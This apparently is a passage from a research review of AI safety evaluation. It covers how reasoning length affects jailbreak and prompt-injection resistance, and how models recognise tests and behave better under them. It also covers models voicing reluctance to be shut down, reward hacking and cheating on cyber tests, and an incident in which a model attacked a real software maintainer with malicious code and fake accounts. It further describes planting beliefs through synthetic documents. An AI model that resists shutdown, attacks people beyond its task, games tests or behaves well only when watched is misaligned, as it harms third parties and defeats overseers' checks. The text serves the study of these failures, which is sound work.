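How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction in a document wants the model to act on it, so a bad sentence in the reasoning may do no harm. But someone who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can read them in the reasoning, even if the model refuses in its final answer. When the reasoning is visible, a test that scores only final answers can therefore show a model becoming safer while it leaks more.

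Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Some models call software tools while they reason, and a call can do damage before the model gives its final answer. In a simulation of such calls, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Participants in a public contest also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

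### Refusing harmful requests

Evidence on harmful requests is more mixed. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on 60 forbidden requests, each combined with 35 known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They scored only the worst tenth of the responses to each request, which approximates the results of an attacker who knows what works best. That score improved almost steadily as the models reasoned longer.

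A different group, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, found the opposite. They compared refusal rates with reasoning off and with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, using three published types of attack:

| | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | GLM-4.6, off | GLM-4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Attack A | 92.3% | 57.4% | 95.2% | 70.6% |
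| Attack B | 85.6% | 73.1% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Attack C | 46.4% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 39.6% |

The paper's explanation is that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the original prompt. Another possibility is that some of these attacks disguise the request, and the model can't decipher it without reasoning. That would be the same effect that made some of OpenAI's attacks more successful at first. The two studies also may not conflict, because switching reasoning on is a different change from extending it.

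The paper also makes a broader claim, that deeper reasoning causes "alignment collapse", and the support for this is weaker. Part of it comes from maths problems with distracting material added. The measure is

relative loss = (accuracy on clean problems − accuracy with distraction) / accuracy on clean problems

With one kind of distraction, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 28.8% without reasoning to 32.9% at 4,096 reasoning tokens. Its accuracy on the clean problems rose faster, from 31.7% to 49.2%, so the relative loss from the distraction grew from 9% to 33%. Performance therefore didn't collapse, and mathematical accuracy is a poor stand-in for alignment. With a milder distraction, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 3.3 points at its longest reasoning setting.

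The study is recent, but the models it tested all date from 2025 and are fairly old. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald et al., 2026) suggests one reason results differ between models. It found that, in models that process images, extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust. One model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers strengthened its image-processing component, and then it gained a lot.

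Refusal rates with short reasoning have been a good guide to those with long reasoning, except when the model is under attack. In that case, an evaluator can't safely assume even whether longer reasoning will raise or lower the refusal rate.

### Counting the attacker's compute

All these tests limit the attacker as well as the model. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, published on Hugging Face in May 2026, Tommaso Cerruti argues that evaluators should treat the attacker's compute as part of the threat. An attacker can generate many versions of a prompt, use another model to improve them, and use more compute on the ones that look promising. A large budget is rational if the payoff is large enough. Cerruti wants evaluators to report risk at several levels of attacker effort and to attach those conditions to any claim that a model is safe. For example, they might report that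 a model resisted 95% of attacks with 4,000 tokens of reasoning against an attacker with 25 tries.

OpenAI's test with human attackers shows why this matters. An average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level corresponds to about a 9% chance per attempt, and 22.6 attempts at the highest level to about 4%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

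| Attempts | Lowest reasoning level | Highest reasoning level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 61% | 36% |
| 50 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% |

Longer reasoning helps against someone who tries ten times but hardly helps against someone who tries a hundred times. The figures are only a rough guide because people learn from their failures, so the attempts were not really independent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* (2026) makes the same point about automated attacks, which can send thousands of prompts until one works. Tests with only a few attempts systematically understate the risk from such attacks.

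Counting attempts is a crude way to measure an attacker's effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) note that the compute needed for different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude, and they propose measuring attack success against the attacker's total compute instead. On a paid service, the attacker may also have to pay for the model's reasoning. Longer reasoning would then benefit the defender by making each attempt more expensive, which counting attempts doesn't measure.

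Cerruti offers a proposal without an experiment, but the case for it is strong. If a developer doubles a model's reasoning and an attacker responds with ten times as many attempts, a test that changes only the model's reasoning will give a misleading result.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can also make a model perform worse without any attacker. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models for this effect on tasks they wrote for the purpose. In a controlled setup, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In a natural setup, they set no reasoning budget, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

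In one task, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, then given irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then asked how many fruits the person has. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probabilities and about 80% with the code. Its reasoning tended to reach the simple answer, then return to the irrelevant details. As reasoning length increased, OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probabilities and became more accurate with the code.

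Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study are the best predictor. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict much less. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. Models also did worse on logic puzzles when they reasoned for longer, most consistently in the natural version. The longest attempts contained a lot of second-guessing.

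Gema and colleagues did not find these declines on standard arithmetic tests, where accuracy stayed high. Their tasks show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. The results also differ by model. Some pairs of model and task improved with longer reasoning, and many showed no clear trend. Still, when a capability test contains distracting or misleading material, the highest score may come from a medium reasoning budget or from no reasoning, so a longer budget isn't automatically the stricter test.

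### What models say about being shut down

The same study included 15 sets of questions about attitudes relevant to safety. One set, Survival Instinct, consists of two-choice questions about the model being switched off or replaced. The score is the share of answers that do not express a wish to survive.

Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed between 71% and 72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 usually denied having any such preference. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described something like a "deep reluctance" to stop, while questioning whether the feeling was real.

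An evaluator who required a model to accept shutdown in most answers would pass Sonnet 4 at short reasoning and fail it at long reasoning. But Gema and colleagues chose to focus on this set of questions because its trends were clear, while most of the other sets were flat or noisy. With 15 sets and several models, a few clear trends could arise by chance. The questions also measure what a model says in a multiple-choice test, which may poorly predict what it would do if someone tried to switch it off.

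On some questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models scored lower with reasoning switched on, but their scores mostly levelled off as the reasoning got longer. If that pattern is common, results with a modest amount of reasoning predict results with much longer reasoning fairly well, while results without reasoning predict neither. Sonnet 4's decline is an exception, and Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the full range of reasoning lengths.

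### Consistent and random failures

Two models with the same score can fail in very different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on a question into a consistent part, the bias, and a random part, the variance:

error = bias² + variance

They then define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that is random:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

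Suppose a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If a model gets a question wrong with probability p, then bias² is p², the variance is p × (1 − p), and the two add up to p. Take two models that each average two wrong answers on a ten-question test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Always wrong on two questions, never on the rest | Wrong 20% of the time on every question |
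| Total bias² | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 |
| Total variance | 0 | 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

The study's main measure uses a different formula for error, but a squared version like this one gave similar results.

One run is enough to find both of model A's weak points. Model B has a 33% chance of getting any given question right five times in a row, so five runs could easily miss its failures on that question. Rarer failures are much harder to find. If a model does something dangerous in 5% of attempts at a scenario, five runs will miss it 77% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Hägele and colleagues used at least 30 runs per question. AISI gives models five attempts at each cyber task, which would be too few to rule out a random failure of this kind.

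To see whether reasoning length affects the mix, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and some of the same safety questions. Errors were more random on questions that made the models reason longer. Those questions were also harder, so they divided the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Programming attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

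However, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence on the science questions for every model except Sonnet 4. The paper's headline finding, that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, therefore describes attempts that happened to run long and does not mean that raising the budget makes failures more random. OpenAI also found that a higher setting helped but unusually long attempts went badly.

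Evaluators therefore have no clear reason to expect more random failures when they raise the reasoning budget on the same questions. They do have reason to expect more on harder and longer tasks, and will need to run each of those tasks more times. When a task only needs an answer, averaging several answers can help. Averaging four of model B's answers would cut its variance from 1.6 to 0.4 and its error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

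Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is limited because the tasks had well-defined targets, and they do not believe that flawed training goals contributed meaningfully to the errors. They acknowledge that consistent errors could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

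### Acting in real time

*RT-Safe* (October 2026), a benchmark of agents that must act in real time, compared eight models at their default reasoning effort and at a higher one, with 288 episodes at each level. Task success hardly changed (94.1% to 94.8%), but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. A likely reason is that a model that thinks for longer reacts later to changes in its surroundings. The share of episodes that were both successful and safe also fell, from 0.7% to zero, but that is a difference of only two episodes, so the collision count is much better evidence.

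The average hides differences between models. One model, Sol, averaged 36.8 collisions per episode at low effort, 28.2 at medium effort and 31.5 at high effort. With 36 episodes at each setting, some of that variation could be chance. But if the pattern is real, testing only at low or high effort would miss the safest setting. In a task like this, a safety result applies only to the reasoning effort and response time that the evaluator tested.

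## Behavioural tests that models recognise as tests

A model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it can give a misleading result, even when the developer tests it with the same reasoning effort and token budget that its users will have. This evaluation awareness matters most for behavioural evaluations, which are meant to predict how a model will behave in real use.

### Recognising, saying and acting

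People often use "evaluation awareness" loosely for three different things: a model recognising that it is in a test, saying so (usually in its written reasoning, with a remark like "This appears to be a test"), and acting differently as a result. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for keeping these apart, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently.

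A test result becomes misleading only when the model acts differently. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 10% of cases when it doesn't. It recognises most tests and occasionally mistakes real use for a test:

| Setting | Share of cases the model takes for a test | Overall rate of rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test | 90% | 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.9% |
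| Ordinary use | 5% | 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55% |

The developer measures 1.9%, and users get a rate five times as high. If the two settings are otherwise alike, the gap is the product of two differences:

gap = (share taken for tests in testing − share taken for tests in use) × (rule-breaking when the model suspects no test − rule-breaking when it suspects one)

Here the gap is 0.85 × 9, or 7.65 percentage points. It disappears if the model can't tell the settings apart or behaves the same way in both.

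Running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem, since a model that breaks the rule 1.9% of the time everywhere would produce the same results. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues more generally that any finite set of test results fits many possible models, including some that behave quite differently outside the test. Santos-Grueiro also shows that the difference between a model's behaviour inside and outside the test has an upper limit, which depends on how much information about the setting reaches the parts of the model that choose its actions. In several small experiments, training a model to ignore this information reduced the bad behaviour. But in some of them the behaviour faded while the information remained in the model, so good behaviour doesn't prove that the model can no longer tell whether it is being tested.

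### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance. According to Santos-Grueiro, they could still do so without explicit markers of a test. But asking a model whether something is a test may suggest the idea to it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also points out that the answer does not reveal whether the model recognised the test while doing the task.

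An August 2026 study, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition inside six open-weight models instead. The researchers wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. For each pair, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) and averaged the differences:

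v = (1/16) × Σ (activations for the user version − activations for the evaluator version)

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activations that runs from "test" to "real use". A new prompt is scored by how far its activations lie along v. The researchers scored real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At each model's best-performing layer, a random MASK question looked more test-like than a random WildChat message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the best layer inflates the result a little, and the two sources also differ in topic and style, so the score may partly reflect format.

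The models' responses rarely mentioned being in a test. GPT-5.4 rated 3,000 responses per model from 0 to 3 for signs of test awareness, and it gave at least 93.9% of each model's responses a zero. The internal score barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with a rank correlation that stayed below 0.19. But when the researchers pushed activations towards the "test" end, several models mentioned tests more often, so the internal signal can influence what a model writes.

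How often a model appears to mention a test also depends heavily on the judge's instructions. On the 0-to-3 scale, the judge had to choose the lower score when in doubt, and it found some awareness in 3% to 6% of responses from the Olmo models after their later training. When the same judge rated responses from 0 to 100, it found some awareness in about 57% to 67%. Developers often publish rates of stated awareness, but a rate such as 5% is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

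Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide over time, because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) link this growing ability to improvements in pretraining.

### Whether awareness changes conduct

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. *Scheming* means secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply. The researchers trained models to reason, before acting, about written principles against covert actions such as hiding information from a user. Covert actions became rarer after the training, which may be because the models had become more honest or because they had become better at noticing when their honesty was being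 tested.

To find out whether recognising a test affected behaviour, the researchers added passages about being in a test to a model's reasoning, or removed them, and let the model continue. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning treated the situation as a test. Heidari and colleagues take this to mean that some of the improvement after training may reflect awareness rather than better alignment. The result doesn't show that awareness explains all of the improvement. To separate the two, an evaluator would have to compare the models before and after training at the same level of awareness. The method is also somewhat artificial, because the model has to continue from reasoning that the researchers have edited.

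Other studies disagree about how large the effect is. Heidari and colleagues review several of them:

- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) also inserted reasoning about tests, this time in open-weight reasoning models, and found that it had little effect on benchmark behaviour.
- Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention tests tend to behave more safely, and that in one model, Kimi K2.5, awareness caused more refusals on a safety benchmark.
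- Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

The last result is awkward for developers who rely on stated awareness, because a search of the models' reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model. The note should have made no difference if the models had already silently assumed they were being tested, so evaluators could use one to check for that assumption. However, the note also hints at what the evaluator wants to see, and a change in behaviour may come from that hint.

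The studies show fairly clearly that awareness of being tested can change what some models do. But the effect ranges from negligible to large depending on the model and the test, so the studies don't support a standard correction to scores. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

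Awareness can also distort capability tests. On 2 of 1,266 problems in a web-research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find the answer by searching, worked out which benchmark it was taking, and decrypted the answer key.

### Awareness and reinforcement learning

Schoen and colleagues also found that models talked more about being tested as RL went on. The increase was large even when the RL aimed only at capability and included no anti-scheming training. A developer can therefore make its safety tests less reliable just by training a model to be more capable.

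Developers of open models publish checkpoints, so researchers can track how stated awareness changes during training. According to Heidari and colleagues, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) did this for OLMo 3. Stated awareness was negligible during pretraining, rose substantially when the developers trained the model on example answers, fell during training on preferences between answers, and rose again during RL with verifiable rewards. Aranguri and Bloom found that extending only the RL stage roughly doubled stated awareness.

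In their own measurements of the same family, Heidari and colleagues found a smaller role for RL. The models already distinguished tests from real use internally after pretraining. This distinction became sharper when they were trained on example answers, then hardly changed. During the final, reasoning-focused stage, the share of responses that stated some awareness of being tested rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the larger model and from 2.5% to 3.2% in the smaller one, where it remained below its level two stages earlier. The later stages may mostly affect how readily a model talks about tests, rather than how well it recognises them. That would fit both sets of results, but the evidence comes from one family of models and a judge whose scores vary a lot with its instructions.

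If RL does make models recognise more tests, measured rule-breaking can fall without any improvement for users. Suppose the model in the table above recognised 20% of tests early in RL and 90% by the end. Its measured rate of rule-breaking would fall from 8.2% to 1.9%, even if it behaved the same as before both when it thought it was being tested and when it did not. Users would still see a rate of 9.55%. Comparing the checkpoints would therefore wrongly suggest that RL had made the model safer.

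RL might also widen the gap between how models behave with and without oversight. In *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026), RL greatly strengthened one model's tendency to follow a policy only under oversight. The researchers had instilled goals in that model before RL, and a control model without those goals mostly did not develop the tendency, so RL alone was not responsible.

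### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In these experiments, a model that suspects it is being tested behaves better. An incident at AISI in July 2026 raised the opposite possibility, that a model might behave worse because it thinks nothing around it is real.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a capture-the-flag task, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

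Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI did not yet know how far the model believed they were. If the model attacked because of this belief, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

AISI checked this in October by replaying the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a compacted summary of the model's earlier work. They stopped just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while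 another program generated fake replies to its commands so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the information about the victim had no visible effect on the attack rate, and the model attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

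Mythos 5 would have done well on a test that only asked whether such an attack was acceptable. Five other models frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm: Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The size of this mismatch depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models.

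Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks encourages it, but they could not confirm this because they had no access to the training data.

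The replay was a simulation, so a model that recognised this without saying so would have been right to think that nobody could get hurt. The edited summaries also contradicted themselves, because they kept the model's earlier claims that the target was staged alongside the added facts. Both problems are reasons to doubt the exact rates, but they do much less to explain why Mythos 5 attacked after saying that a real person would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

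### Fewer attacks or more recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was common. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
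| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw no workable way to attack, and in the replay of the July incident, where the attack was already under way, it often went ahead. A more skilled model with the same attitude would attack more, which may partly explain why rates rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A low rate of bad conduct can therefore result from a lack of capability, and may not last when RL or a larger token budget makes the model more capable.

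Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they are also far more likely to suspect that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer models' awareness of being tested.

At least some of the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is probably real. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. Awareness could then explain the whole fall in the attack rate, from 60% to 0.3%, only if Mythos 5.1 recognised 99.5% of the tests. Recognition that high can't be ruled out, because a model may recognise a test without its output showing it, and some models can identify nearly every test when asked.

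In 89% of samples, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. A model may attack more than it would in reality if it believes its surroundings are fake, but less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. The same scenario can prompt both beliefs, so an evaluator may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

### Making simulated tests more realistic

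The most obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026) by giving more inference compute to Petri, an automated testing tool. In Petri, one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the computer system while the model being tested responds.

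Normally the auditor writes each message once. In the new method, a second copy of the model under test criticises the message and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. The auditor runs this process in four parallel chains, each with two rounds of revision, and sends the message judged most realistic overall.

To measure realism, the researchers showed each model a full test transcript beside a real one and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript half the time.

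| Model | Ordinary Petri | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Realism improved for all four models and kept improving as the auditor used more compute, but every model could still usually spot the test. Spotting it is easier in this comparison than in a real test, where the model has no genuine transcript beside it. But the model under test both guides the revisions and judges the result, so the gains may partly reflect that model's own standard of realism.

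A second method places the model inside the software that real programmers use, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21% on coding scenarios, but none of the other four models got above 3%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

Models also behaved differently in more realistic scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests but went along with similar harm when it came up gradually in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour than in the ordinary tests, because the realistic scenarios lacked the dramatic setups that had provoked it into drastic steps, like emailing a regulator. The ordinary tests had probably made GPT-5.5 look worse than it is.

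Apart from its price, the method's drawback is that auditors aiming for realism drift away from what the evaluator wanted to test, especially when GPT-5.5 is the critic. For about the same price, an evaluator could instead lengthen audits from 30 turns to 235. The longer audits found more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend longer audits for finding as many failures as possible, and refinement where an evaluator worries that models are gaming the tests. Since the newest models are the hardest to fool, developers will increasingly need refinement.

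### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to test models on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's version, called *deployment simulation*. OpenAI takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for known and new kinds of misconduct, which gives a predicted rate for each kind. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model to check the predictions. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release.

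Simulating deployment makes models much less likely to recognise a test. Asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was at most 2.6 times the rate for real conversations, or about 14%. Given the 9-point difference in conduct from the earlier example, these rates would make results differ from real conversations by about 8.4 points in traditional tests and less than 0.8 points in simulated deployments.

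Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release and OpenAI had an older test for comparison. The older test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The simulation's predicted rates were only rough, generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

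For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with a naive prediction that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misconduct but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate really changed. This result matters more for a release decision, because a developer already knows the old rates.

The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. The simulation would have caught this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, whereas a traditional test could not have measured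 it until someone thought to look for it.

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For three recent models, the predicted rates of misconduct were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for kinds of misconduct linked to tool use as for other kinds.

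They also ranked models by how often their WildChat replies contained a problem. Eleven of these models had published Petri scores, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is mildly reassuring about artificial tests, because if awareness inflated some models' Petri scores much more than others', the two rankings should differ. But Sheahan and Carroll note that both rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. Agreement on those faults is only weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

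Any method that samples ordinary use has difficulty detecting rare misconduct. Replaying 100,000 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens three times in 100,000, but only about a 10% chance of seeing one that happens once in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a week would have about 100 of those rarer failures every week. Old conversations also can't include tasks that people will only give to a better model. If RL or cheaper inference leads users to leave a model working alone overnight, last year's conversations will contain few examples of that.

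Long tasks with tools are the hardest to replay, because the new model may issue a command that the old one never tried, and a simulator then has to supply a believable result. OpenAI tested simulated replays on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. With a basic simulator, another model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only network services. The 49.5% is not comparable with Ahlqvist and colleagues' figure, because they compared whole transcripts, which is a harder test for a simulation to pass than one continuation of a real session. Most outside evaluators lack access to records like OpenAI's, so their simulations of long tasks would probably be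 much easier to recognise.

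## Reward-seeking and cheating after reinforcement learning

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. But RL can also make a model behave worse in tests, because a model that has learned to pursue scores may cheat to get a good one.

### How RL rewards a cheat

Suppose a developer uses RL to train a model to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The scoring program runs the function on three lists, which the model can see, and gives a reward if all three answers are right. The model can write a function that works on any list, or one that recognises those three lists and returns the expected answers. Both earn the reward, even though the second can't find the median of any other list.

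Suppose the model takes the shortcut in 10% of its early attempts. The shortcut passes 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass only 30% of the time because the model isn't yet good at the task. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their pass rates, the shortcut's share grows from 10% to 25%, then to 50%, 75% and 90%. If honest attempts had also passed 90% of the time, the share would have stayed at 10%. Real RL adjusts a model's weights instead of copying whole attempts, so these numbers are only illustrative. But for the same reason, models are most likely to learn to cheat on hard tasks with weak checks.

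*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes *reward hacking* as scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way. *Reward-seeking* is a broader tendency. A reward-seeking model has some representation of the grader, meaning whatever assigns its score, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader, whereas a reward-seeker works out what the grader checks in each new task. If the grader checks carefully, a reward-seeker may do excellent, honest work, which makes the tendency hard to notice.

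### What tests of harmful answers miss

Many older behavioural tests ask a model a harmful question and check whether it refuses, but the median task contains nothing to refuse. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety research has concentrated on harmful outputs from finished models and paid much less attention to what models do during training.

Zhang and colleagues trained eight small models with RL on ordinary programming problems and added a background story to the prompt, for example that the developers might abandon the model if it performed poorly. They checked whether the model's code did anything harmful, such as changing the model's recorded accuracy. With only the background story, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote harmful code at least once in 74.4% of training runs, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on did so in 5.8%. The researchers wrote the stories to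 give the models a motive, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary training. They do not class the behaviour as reward hacking, because the reward did not depend on it. But a test that counts refusals would have missed all of this behaviour, because every programming problem was harmless.

More questions of the same type would not help, because refusal tests are graded too, and a reward-seeker that expects credit for refusing will refuse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developer's intentions act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

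Asking models about cheating is not much better. In its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR concluded that models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. AISI later found that all five frontier models in a set of cyber tests took banned shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time.

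### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

To tell a reward-seeker from an honest model, an evaluator has to create a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's and see which the model follows. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with four checkpoints from one RL run of o3 that trained for capability and included no safety training.

The researchers trained beliefs about the grader's preferences into the checkpoint. Stating those preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or take them for a test. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. Then they trained the checkpoint on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining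 text. The documents never show an AI model acting on the preferences, so the checkpoint could not simply copy the behaviour.

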